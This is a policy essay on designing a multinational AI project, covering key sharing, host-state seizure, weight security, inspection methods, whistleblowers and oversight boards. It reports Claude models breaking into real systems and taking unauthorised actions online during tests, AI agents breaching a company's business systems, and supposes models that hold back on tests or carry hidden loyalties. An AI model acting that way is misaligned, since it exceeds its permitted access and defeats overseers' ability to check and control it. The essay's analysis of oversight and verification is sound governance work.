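Shamir's proof doesn't protect shares that members send over a connection with outdated encryption. The NSA warns that adversaries already record encrypted traffic, hoping to read it later. Someone who recorded six shares in transit could rebuild the key once they broke the connection's encryption, and would then need only a copy of the encrypted weights to decrypt the model. Sending the shares by courier avoids this risk. IANA moves its key material by hand in sealed bags, and has several people carry temporary shares so that no single courier can reassemble the key.

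Forged signatures are the greater danger because they would undo several controls at once. An attacker could use them to issue a false licence, install firmware that ignores the rules, or trigger the kill switches. A forged attestation could also make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one, and honest key holders would then send it their shares of the key.

Switching to ML-DSA fixes this only once machines stop accepting the old signatures. Valsorda makes the same point about the internet, where an attacker needs only one remaining vulnerable key. For the project's most important orders, the machines could require two signatures based on different mathematics, so a forger would have to break both. CIRG advises combining schemes with different foundations and building systems in which operators can replace each scheme quickly.

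Chips may be the hardest part to replace. Many carry an attestation key set at the factory, usually an elliptic-curve key, that no software update can change. The founders should settle the signature scheme before they order the chips. If they buy 100,000 with the wrong kind of key, they will have to replace the hardware or do without trustworthy attestation for about as long as the chips last.

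## Stopping the host country from seizing the project

Any country where a merged project has a data centre, called a host state, can use its courts, police and army against the project. It can take milder steps long before it sends in soldiers, and these deserve the most attention because a government can justify them easily and repeat them.

| Host's step | What it can achieve | What it can't achieve alone | Main defence |
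|---|---|---|---|
| Legal orders | Stop work, keep foreigners out, choose who may use a model | Decrypt weights when other members hold the keys | Immunities that bind the host's own officials |
| Pressure on staff and suppliers | Get individuals to obey or inform without a public order | Make a large, unwilling team do good research | Staff from several countries, who can report the pressure |
| Cutting power or network links | Halt the site, or block shutdown orders from abroad | Get a working model | Sites in other countries, and chip licences that expire |
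| Entering the site | Take the chips, the stored weights and perhaps a running model | Stop sites in other countries | Other members' ability to respond |

The host needs some of these powers. If a model were escaping from a site in Texas, every member would want the local authorities to cut the electricity at once. But events in June 2026 showed how quickly a power to stop work can become a power to choose who may continue it. A treaty should therefore let the host stop any machine on its soil, but require the other members' consent before it copies the weights, restarts a model or uses one.

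### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for a small group of trusted partners, who could use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

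The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such a letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

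The two sides disagree about what led to it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen evidence of only a narrow technique that exposed minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, so a government that wants information about a developer may be able to get it from one of the developer's suppliers.

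Outside checks came only after the letter. Six days later, four members of Congress asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested comparable models, and who could restore access (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A company sued on 23 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department had the authority, because someone who sends a prompt to a model never receives its weights or code. The rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the order also applied to Canadians and Germans. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one.

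On 26 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, partly lifted the order. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let a list of organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, and he kept the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access to both models returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

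By then, Anthropic had promised government testers earlier access to new models and offered compute for government research. It had also agreed to work with officials on release protocols for current and future models, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The article adds that the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

The order began as a halt for everyone. Two weeks later, the government was deciding which organisations could use one of the world's most capable models, and Anthropic describes the chosen organisations as American. This arrangement lasted only a few days, and nobody has shown that officials wanted it for its own sake. But one department had created a mild form of exclusive access with two letters.

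A merged project would be more exposed than Anthropic was. Eight of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan would be foreign, and the project would hire a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to build its AI. The US government could send its letter to that contractor rather than to the international body. Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to model weights, so an order limited to weights would probably be easier to defend in court. Such an order could bar every British or Japanese engineer from accessing them. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the government's unpublished framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

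The founding treaty could prevent much of this. It should extend the project's immunity to the contractor's work, and the host's export law should treat any founding member's nationals working for the project as the host's own citizens. Any order to the contractor, except one to stop a machine, should be void until every founding member has seen it. An order to stop a machine should also apply to the host's agencies, and lapse after two weeks unless the members extend it.

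The treaty could also set a penalty for breaking these rules. If the host barred another member's staff from a site, the chips there would receive no new licences. The host could still expel a suspected spy, as governments do with diplomats, provided the spy's country could send a replacement within a day or two.

### Immunities and shared sites in practice

CERN already has the kind of immunity an AI project would want. Under its 1955 agreement with Switzerland, Swiss officials need the Director-General's consent to enter the site, and staff have legal immunity for their official work. France granted similar protections when the laboratory expanded across the border. But host agreements often reserve the government's right to protect its security, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the US government used national security to justify the June order. An AI project's treaty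 should let the host government use any such exception only to stop machines.

Immunity also depends on someone being able to enforce it. In December 1979, the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the staff of the American embassy in Tehran, but Iran held them for another 13 months.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American plan that President Truman received in March 1946, considered what to do about a host country that broke its word. It proposed that an international body own the world's dangerous atomic plants. The body's charter would contain principles for placing the plants to keep a "strategic balance" between countries, and the body would recruit its staff "on a truly international basis". The report accepted that a country could still seize the plants on its territory, but argued that a seizure would be "a clear signal of warlike intent" and would leave other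 countries able to act against the offender.

The argument depends on the other countries having time to act. After seizing a uranium plant, a government would still have to make bombs, and other countries would have plants of their own, but a government that seizes a data centre running a model already has the finished product.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the scheme to the United Nations in *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The proposed authority would own everything from uranium mines to enrichment plants and license the safer activities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift and sure punishment", a phrase the Australian foreign minister, Evatt, cabled home in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. The Soviet Union instead proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones, as the American ambassador in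 Moscow, Smith (1946), reported. Only the United States had any at the time. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first, and the talks failed, so nobody tested whether spreading the plants would work.

Egypt, as host country, seized the Suez Canal in 1956. The company that ran the canal had its headquarters in Paris, and the British government owned about 44 per cent of it. On 26 July, President Nasser nationalised the company while his men took over its offices. His decree threatened employees with prison if they left their posts. Britain and France froze Egyptian assets, and in September most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through the canal walked out. Egypt kept the traffic moving with its own pilots and new recruits. Britain, France and Israel then invaded, but had to withdraw under pressure, mostly from the United States. Egypt kept the canal and later compensated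 the shareholders.

The owners overestimated how hard their experts would be to replace. A host that seized a model able to do AI research might replace the project's foreign engineers more easily than Egypt replaced the pilots.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine had built some of the missiles and might eventually have replaced the controls, but in 1994 it agreed to give up the warheads in return for compensation and security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia broke its assurances by seizing Crimea in 2014.

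The codes gave the other governments several years to negotiate. A split encryption key could give the members similar time, but only for stored weights. Ukraine's later experience is also a warning to any member that considers giving up its keys or chips in return for a promise.

### Half the data centres in the United States

MacAskill's plan puts half of the project's compute in the United States, where electricity is relatively cheap and easy to expand. This would also make the project more attractive to the US government. The draft treaty puts the other half "on the territory of a Founding Member country or countries". But the United States is also a founding member, so this wording would allow the whole project to be on American soil. Changing "a Founding Member" to "another Founding Member" would fix this. The treaty should also cap the share of each remaining country, because otherwise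 the whole second half could go to a single country, such as Canada.

With the wording corrected, a seizure would leave the United States with half of the project's chips and its partners with the other half. If both sides had the model's weights, they could run equal numbers of copies. The partners would have to act together, since each of the eight would have only a sixteenth of the project's compute on average.

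This balance leaves out chips that don't belong to the project. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the United States controlled about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Their chart lists the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the United States and 79,000 for the rest of the G7, a ratio of almost 14 to 1. The ratio is more useful than the totals because such counts miss many of the world's chips.

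Let the world's AI compute in late 2025 be 100 units. The United States has 75, and suppose its eight partners have 6. The project buys *P* new units and puts half of them in the United States. If the US government then seizes the project's American sites and also commandeers private chips in the country, its advantage over its partners is

(75 + *P*/2) / (6 + *P*/2)

| Size of the project | American compute after a seizure | Partners' compute | American advantage |
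|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 80 | 11 | 7.3 to 1 |
| 50 units | 100 | 31 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 100 units | 125 | 56 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 200 units | 175 | 106 | 1.7 to 1 |

Even a project as large as the world's entire stock of AI compute in 2025 would leave the United States with more than twice its partners' compute. For the two sides to be equal, the share *s* of the project on American soil would have to be

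*s* = ½ − 34.5/*P*

That is 15.5 per cent for a project of 100 units. A project smaller than 69 units couldn't balance American compute even if it put nothing in the United States. The founders could instead merge all the existing chips and divide them equally, but they would have to ship about 46 per cent of America's AI compute abroad.

The table assumes that the US government can use every private chip in the country. In practice, many serve hospitals, banks and other customers who would object, and requisitioning them would take time. The partners also don't need equal compute to discourage a seizure. Even so, a limit that counts only the project's chips does little to restrain a host that has most of the remaining chips.

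It would be easier to control where the weights go. The treaty could forbid the project from loading a new model at any site until a site in at least one other country has a working copy and enough chips to run it. The host could then never seize the only copy. Each extra site would give thieves another target, so I would use two or three well-guarded sites instead of one in each founding country.

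### What the partners could still do

If the host seizes a site while a model is running there, and the staff can get the unencrypted weights out of memory, copying two terabytes of them takes less than three minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. The host could then run the model on private chips, which the project's kill switches don't cover.

| Partners' leverage | Before the host has a running copy | Afterwards |
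|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips and chipmaking machines | Strong, because the next training run needs them | Slow, because existing chips keep working |
| Recalling their researchers | Strong if the project can't replace them | Weak if the model can do their jobs |
| Disabling the project's chips | Strong while the weights stay on those chips | Weak against copies elsewhere |
| Closing their markets | Moderate | Moderate, but weaker if the model makes the host more self-sufficient |
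| Running their own copy | No use unless they already have chips and keys | Strong if they have both |

MacAskill lists several of these as threats the partners could make to get the United States to join. He thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the US would give up so little by joining. But a government considering a seizure after AGI would expect to gain a lot, so threats that worked in the founding talks might not deter it.

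The partners' best-known advantage is their control of chip supplies, but cutting off the host would take years to have its full effect. If AI chips last four years and wear out evenly, a host that received no new ones would lose a quarter of its original stock each year. A host with 80 units would take almost three and a half years to fall to the 11 units its partners have in the smallest project in the table. The host would also try to make chips at home, although its factories would eventually need Dutch machines, parts and engineers.

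The partners' own copy would probably be their most useful asset. Under the 6-of-9 key rule, the eight other founders could decrypt a stored model without American consent, while the United States would have to seize the weights while they were in use or persuade five other founders to cooperate. But even with a working copy, the partners would still be far behind if they didn't have enough chips.

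They could also threaten to publish the weights or give them to China. That might deter a seizure, since the host would lose exclusive control of the model. But carrying out the threat would put a dangerous model in many more hands and could cause the rogue AI disaster that the project was meant to prevent, so I would leave the threat out of the treaty.

### Threatening to destroy the data centres

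Countries without a vote might threaten to destroy the project's data centres. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state that feared a rival would soon dominate it would sabotage the rival's AI project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and going on to missile strikes on data centres or power stations. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

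A 2026 proposal would build this threat into a merged project. An international organisation would control most frontier compute at a few sites far from cities. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch the chips off remotely. If a government captured a site and disabled the switches, any state with the means could bomb it. This last resort would work even if the wrong people had gained control of the organisation itself.

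The plan has advantages. Its 30 per cent threshold works out to three of the nine founders, the same number suggested earlier for ordering a pause. A missile also doesn't depend on the chips' software, so it could stop a rogue AI that had disabled the remote switches. Putting the sites far from cities would reduce casualties in an attack and make sense in many designs anyway.

However, the threat works poorly against the United States, the host that matters most. Few of the eight partners could strike a site there, and several depend on American protection. Britain has nuclear missiles, but it draws them from a stock shared with the United States. China and Russia could make a more credible threat, but an attack by either could start a nuclear war. Bombing the original site would also achieve little once the weights were in hundreds of private data centres, and the threat might even lead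 the host to copy the weights sooner.

Deliberately leaving a site open to attack also makes it easier for terrorists and rival governments to strike. A designer should therefore rely mainly on the remote switches, and have the members agree never to protect a captured site from those switches. If outside governments still consider an attack, the members should at least give them a way to voice their concerns and send inspectors first.

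### Whether a seizure is likelier before or after AGI

A simple calculation shows how AGI could change the temptation. Let *V* be the project's value and *s* the share that the host would receive anyway. If a seizure succeeds with probability *p* and the partners can make it cost the host *L* whether or not it succeeds, the host comes out ahead when

*p*(1 − *s*)*V* > *L*

This leaves out the chance that the host loses its original share after a failed attempt. With MacAskill's 52 per cent share and an invented success rate of 80 per cent, the host can expect to gain from a seizure when *V* is more than about 2.6 times *L*. AGI would make the project much more valuable, and it would reduce *L* if the host no longer needed its partners' researchers. Both changes would make a seizure more tempting after AGI, when MacAskill expects the kill switches to matter.

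Giving the host more of the profits would reduce the temptation. With an 80 per cent share, *V* would have to be more than six times *L*. The members could raise the host's share of the profits without giving it more votes, but MacAskill's draft ties both profits and votes to equity. Money would do less to deter a leader who wanted personal power, because they might gain from a seizure even if the country lost.

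A host might also seize the project before AGI if it expected stronger defences later. For example, if its partners could not shut down the current chips from outside the country but could shut down the next generation, the host would have a reason to act before the replacements arrived. The partners should therefore install the shutdown controls with the first chips and load the weights only after testing that the controls work.

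Legal pressure is likely well before AGI. The June order concerned a commercial model and a disputed security flaw, and the government could end the dispute without giving up much. A physical seizure would require it to give up far more and would be harder to reverse, so it seems likelier when AI is about to automate most AI research, or soon afterwards. On Lifland's forecast, that could be as soon as 2027. If tests show that a model is close to automating most AI research before the partners have a working copy and enough chips to run it, the project should stop training until they do.

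## Keeping weights secret while overseers see enough

The partners in a merged project can pause dangerous training or object to a biased model only if they know what the project is doing. Overseers, meaning anyone outside the project's management with the right to inspect it, therefore need access to its models, records and sites. But a spy could bribe or hack each person with access, and a leak would put the weights or methods in the hands of a developer that nobody oversees. If the project keeps overseers out to prevent leaks, its managers can hide an unsafe model or preparations for a power grab.

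### How the risk grows with access

Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of leaking them, through disloyalty, blackmail or carelessness. If people leak independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year among *n* people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The project could also require two people to copy the weights. A leak would then take two unreliable people, and the last column assumes that any two unreliable people always find each other.

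| People with full access | One person can leak | A leak takes two people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 290 | 25% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

If the project has 200 such staff and nine founders each send ten inspectors with the same access, the total rises to 290 and the yearly risk of a leak rises from 18 to 25 per cent. If some governments told their inspectors to spy, so that the average inspector had a 1 per cent chance of leaking each year, the risk would be 67 per cent.

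These figures are invented, and real leaks would not be independent, since one flaw in the inspectors' laptops could expose everything they had seen. But inspectors who could check a model without being able to copy it would add very little to the risk, so the number of inspectors matters less than what each one can take out of the building.

### RAND's five security levels

"Securing AI Model Weights", a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out the five levels usually used to rate the security of weights. Each level describes the attackers that a developer's defences would probably stop.

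| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations, of which the top countries can run over 100 a year |
| 5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they care about most |

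A merged project would be one of those few top-priority targets, so it would need level 5. Brundage makes this level the goal of his plan's first stage. Founders could not buy this security ready-made, because the first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026.

Lisa Thiergart noted in a talk, *Security*, that companies don't publish their security levels, and that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, though companies were moving them into data centres. The latest public indication comes from RAND's July report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, in which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the same five levels to a developer's methods. They think most frontier developers may already take the precautions in the lower levels and could probably start on level 3 now. Levels 4 and 5 would restrict where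 researchers work, travel and talk, and might need government help and years of preparation.

This judgement is about the industry in general and doesn't grade individual companies. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, people behind the 2024 report have also called for a national sprint to level 5, which suggests they don't think the companies are already close.

### The October 2026 incidents

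On 30 September, OpenAI found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, whom prosecutors accused of planting the recorder to capture conversations about the company's technology. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the engineer wasn't authorized to use the room but was recorded on camera near it about six times in September. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

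Later in October, a security start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents entered through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said it never reached customer conversations, source code or weights.

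The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security and had not disclosed all its testing, while Cathedral said it had looked at as little data as possible. Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days attacking Anthropic's own software before giving up and trying a supplier's (Tangermann, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, 2026). Alex Stamos of the coding company Cognition, an outside expert who read Cathedral's draft report, thought the problems were real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better (凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026).

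As far as the companies know, nobody reached the weights in either case. Their methods were more exposed, because a meeting or a message thread can contain the idea behind the next model. The public has only the companies' statements about the weights, and a merged project's members would want better evidence. But the inspectors who provided it would bring their own software and suppliers, which would give attackers more ways in like the one Cathedral used.

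Outside testers can also let a model onto the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, after a mistake in the set-up of an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing. Its staff had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Overseers should therefore test a merged project's most dangerous models at the project's own site, where one set of defences covers everybody.

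### What overseers need to know

Overseers can answer most of the important questions without ever holding the weights.

| What they need to know | Least revealing way to show it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which models exist | Sealed logs of the data centres' traffic, and on-site inspectors who count the chips | Chips at a hidden site |
| What the models can do | Query access, plus tests of dangerous abilities inside a secure facility | A model that recognises the test and holds back |
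| Who uses them, and for what | Sealed logs, which a program inside the facility sorts by user and purpose | A few harmful requests among millions |
| What values the developers trained into them | Tests on the weights and training data inside the facility | A well-hidden loyalty |
| Whether the model in use is the one they tested | Attested software | Tampering by someone with physical access to the machines |

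With query access, an overseer sends prompts and reads the answers while the weights stay on the project's servers. This measures the model's abilities fairly well but is a poor check on its values, because it can miss even simple hidden loyalties.

To look for those, overseers have to run their tools on the weights themselves. They could bring a test program to a secure facility, where project staff would check that it couldn't leak anything. The program would run on an isolated machine, and only a short result in an agreed format would leave the room. A list of 200 passes and fails, for example, holds at most 200 bits. A two-terabyte model holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so a dishonest inspector would need 80 billion such lists to extract the whole model.

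Methods are harder to protect this way, since a useful training trick might fit into one sentence, or a few hundred bits. The project should therefore let the inspectors' programs read the training code without showing the code to the inspectors themselves. If a program flagged something suspicious, two or three specialists could examine that part of the code.

Attestation, the hardware's proof of which software is running, could reduce how much inspectors need to see. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a developer with FlexHEG chips could prove specific facts about how it trained and tested a model. For example, the developer might show only that the model had passed an agreed safety test.

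### Borrowing from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades. They want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but detailed radiation readings would reveal the warhead's design. A device called an information barrier takes the readings, keeps them inside a closed box and shows only a green or red light. The owner has to trust that the box stores nothing, and the inspector has to trust that the owner hasn't rigged it. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such equipment together from 1996 to 2002, but no treaty put it to use.

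Physicists later proposed a zero-knowledge check, which shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a genuine warhead sends 620 particles into a detector. The owner secretly loads the detector with 380 counts beforehand, so it ends up reading 1,000. The owner loads every other detector around the warhead so that it also reaches 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake that sends only 550 particles into the first detector would give a reading of 930.

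An owner who expected the fake could load 450 counts instead. To prevent this, the owner has to prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors. The inspector then decides at random which set to use on the warhead being tested and which to use on one already accepted as genuine, such as a warhead from a missile the inspector picked. If the owner has loaded one set to suit a fake, the inspector has an even chance of exposing the fake. After five rounds, the chance that it goes undetected is about 3 per cent.

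*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) points out that these systems often need special hardware and measure a warhead only once. Measuring only once would be a bigger drawback for AI, because developers update models all the time.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system in which a provider sends each answer with a mathematical proof that the model produced it, without revealing the weights. The system can handle a model with 671 billion weights. If the overseers recorded a fingerprint of the model they had tested, proofs tied to that fingerprint would let a member state check that its ministries were getting the tested model rather than a special version.

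The nuclear comparison has an important limit. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation, because the two carried different numbers of warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable measurement that experts would generally accept for identifying a harmful model before it does harm.

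This is right about whether a model is safe, but overseers can identify a model by comparing fingerprints of its weights, and they can do so more reliably than any nuclear inspector can identify a warhead. Arms-control methods can therefore show that the project is running the model the overseers approved, but that approval is only as reliable as their safety tests.

### What is ready and what needs years

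Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six largely separate ways to check compliance:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that tap the cables between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

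Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect cheaters to evade the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need much less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work.

| Method | Position in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Takes many inspectors, who see a lot |
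| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Shows the chips but not what they compute |
| Whistleblowing and interviews | Nearly ready | Depends on what staff know and dare to say |
| Sealed traffic logs | A detailed design | Nobody has built the device |
| Power sensors | Early measurements | A long way from a full data centre |
| Checks built into chips | Years of work left | May require new chips |

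*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it can't provide continuous monitoring. Cameras are the closest substitute when continuous monitoring is needed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) finds remote video inspection intrusive only while the equipment is being installed. An auditor can also direct a live video tour to confirm where the chips are.

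Sealed logs could let overseers see much more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which devices on every cable into a data centre compute a fingerprint of each message. The overseers receive the fingerprints, and the project keeps the messages. Later the overseers pick fingerprints at random, and the project has to produce the matching messages for checks inside a secure facility. An altered message would not match its fingerprint. Simple optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, so they don't need a processor that both trust. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

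If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding one, however much traffic there is, which would be enough to expose a large side business. A power grab might involve far fewer false records. If only one in a million were false, the overseers would need about three million checks for the same chance of finding one.

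The device also can't stop secret work inside the data centre. It makes the results hard to send out, but a plotter who could read them on a screen inside might not need to send them. Power sensors could help, because training and answering users draw current in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current of an Nvidia H200 chip, including sessions with training deliberately hidden inside work declared as serving users.

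*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that giving inspectors more physical access can often substitute for a technical check that isn't ready. This could allow an earlier agreement, but it increases the risk of leaks. A project founded in 2027 would need more intrusive inspections than one founded after the technical checks work. It could limit that risk with a small resident team of inspectors who leave their own devices outside and follow the same security rules as the staff.

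Hidden sites are harder to deal with. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus much more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. The paper cites Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the data centres holding only 15 per cent. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

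At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is more than three times the threshold Anthropic now recommends to regulators, so a director with a secret site could train a model there without the inspection it should require. The overseers should therefore get the project's chip orders directly from the manufacturers and account for every chip.

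### Compartments and whistleblowers

A project can also limit leaks by dividing its work into compartments, so that employees know only what their jobs require. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this the central principle for protecting methods. At level 2, staff informally share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds codewords and formal lists of who may know what. Level 4 adds encryption between compartments and a rule that two people must be present for the most sensitive material. AI assistants can undo this separation if they have read the whole codebase and answer anyone's questions.

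Compartments also make staff less likely to notice misuse. Suppose 100 people can see how the project sets a model's values, and each has a 5 per cent chance of spotting and reporting a hidden loyalty. The chance that at least one does so is over 99 per cent. In a compartment of five, it is 23 per cent. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a leak each year, the smaller group reduces the yearly risk of a leak from 9.5 to 0.5 per cent. The project would lose most of its chance of catching the hidden loyalty internally in order to reduce leak risk by nine percentage points.

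Brundage worries that too much separation could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. He wants everyone to know who may see what and who can change the model's behaviour, so that staff can quickly disprove a false claim by the leaders.

The project can get much of the benefit of both secrecy and oversight by restricting access to its training methods while letting staff see decisions about values. Competitors mostly want the methods, and staff can review every change to a model's intended values without knowing how engineers carry it out. The compulsory holidays and job rotation in RAND's security level 4 also help against both theft and tampering, because a replacement may notice that a colleague has been copying files or secretly adding odd examples to the training data.

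Staff who notice something wrong also need a safe way to report it. Baker and colleagues favour non-public whistleblower programmes with a narrow scope. An employee could report to security-cleared officials from several countries at a secure office on the site. They could then order a check without exposing the project's methods. The founding treaty should protect anyone who uses this office from prosecution for revealing secrets, since the host state might otherwise use its secrecy laws to keep staff quiet.

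Some of RAND's precautions could be used against whistleblowers. Level 3 includes software that monitors employees for unusual behaviour, which could flag someone collecting evidence. Level 4 includes "canary traps", in which managers give different people slightly different false information and see whose version leaks. Managers could use the same method to find out who had talked to the overseers. The project's security staff should have no access to the reporting office, and the overseers should review any dismissal of someone who has used it.

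This protection will probably weaken as AI agents take over more of the research. Fewer people will see the work, and a director could give the most sensitive tasks to agents that report to nobody else.

### Whether a multinational project can keep secrets

Some critics think a project with many member countries could never stop its technology from spreading, and that this might be reason enough to reject the idea. They can point to Klaus Fuchs, who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British mission and passed details of the atomic bomb's design to the Soviet Union. But Theodore Hall, an American physicist at the same laboratory, did the same, so a purely national project would not have been safe either.

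Supporters reply that a country can be a member without receiving the technology. Intelsat shared its technical information with its members, but an AI project could give each member votes, benefits and a piece of the encryption key without giving it the weights. The project could also admit few members and require them to secure any frontier developers on their territory.

This is a good answer for weights, because a tenth member adds nobody who can copy them, provided its inspectors work through query access and the secure facility. It is less convincing for methods, because researchers from many countries will eventually go home knowing the project's ideas. Brundage's fallback is to rely on having more compute than anyone outside. The founders should plan on that from the start, and when they decide how long they can pause, they should assume that outsiders already have most of their methods.

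## Giving an outside oversight board real power

An inspector who finds a hidden loyalty or a self-copying model has to report it to someone who can act. Member states can settle the largest questions by vote, but they meet rarely and trade favours. A project may therefore also need an oversight board, a small group outside its management that can stop dangerous work. Leading AI companies already have bodies meant to do this, though none has all the powers it would need.

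### The five powers a board needs

- Information that management does not supply. A director who chooses what the board reads can leave out the one experiment that matters.
- A veto over named decisions, including training runs, internal use of new models, changes to a model's intended values and the release of weights. A general duty to "oversee safety" lets management argue that a particular decision falls outside it.
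- A budget and staff of its own. Otherwise the director can starve the board of money, or lend it experts who will later want promotion.
- Protected tenure, so that nobody can dismiss a member for voting the wrong way.
- A way to have its orders carried out when management or the host state refuses.

A weakness in one power can make the other four ineffective. Suppose a halt needs all five powers, and each has an 80 per cent chance of working in a crisis. If they fail independently, the halt works only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of the time. At 95 per cent each, it works 77 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but when a halt needs every power, a designer should probably repair the weakest before improving a strong one.

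### OpenAI's board, before and after 2025

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was set to return, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Three of the four directors who removed Altman lost their seats.

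The board also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of those three, later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, had led to the dismissal. The episode therefore does not show how the staff would have reacted if the board had given them evidence that a model was dangerous.

The employees' threat worked because another company would hire them all. In a merged project with no rivals, they would have nowhere comparable to go. This would make a board's orders easier to enforce, but also make it harder for staff to resist a bad director.

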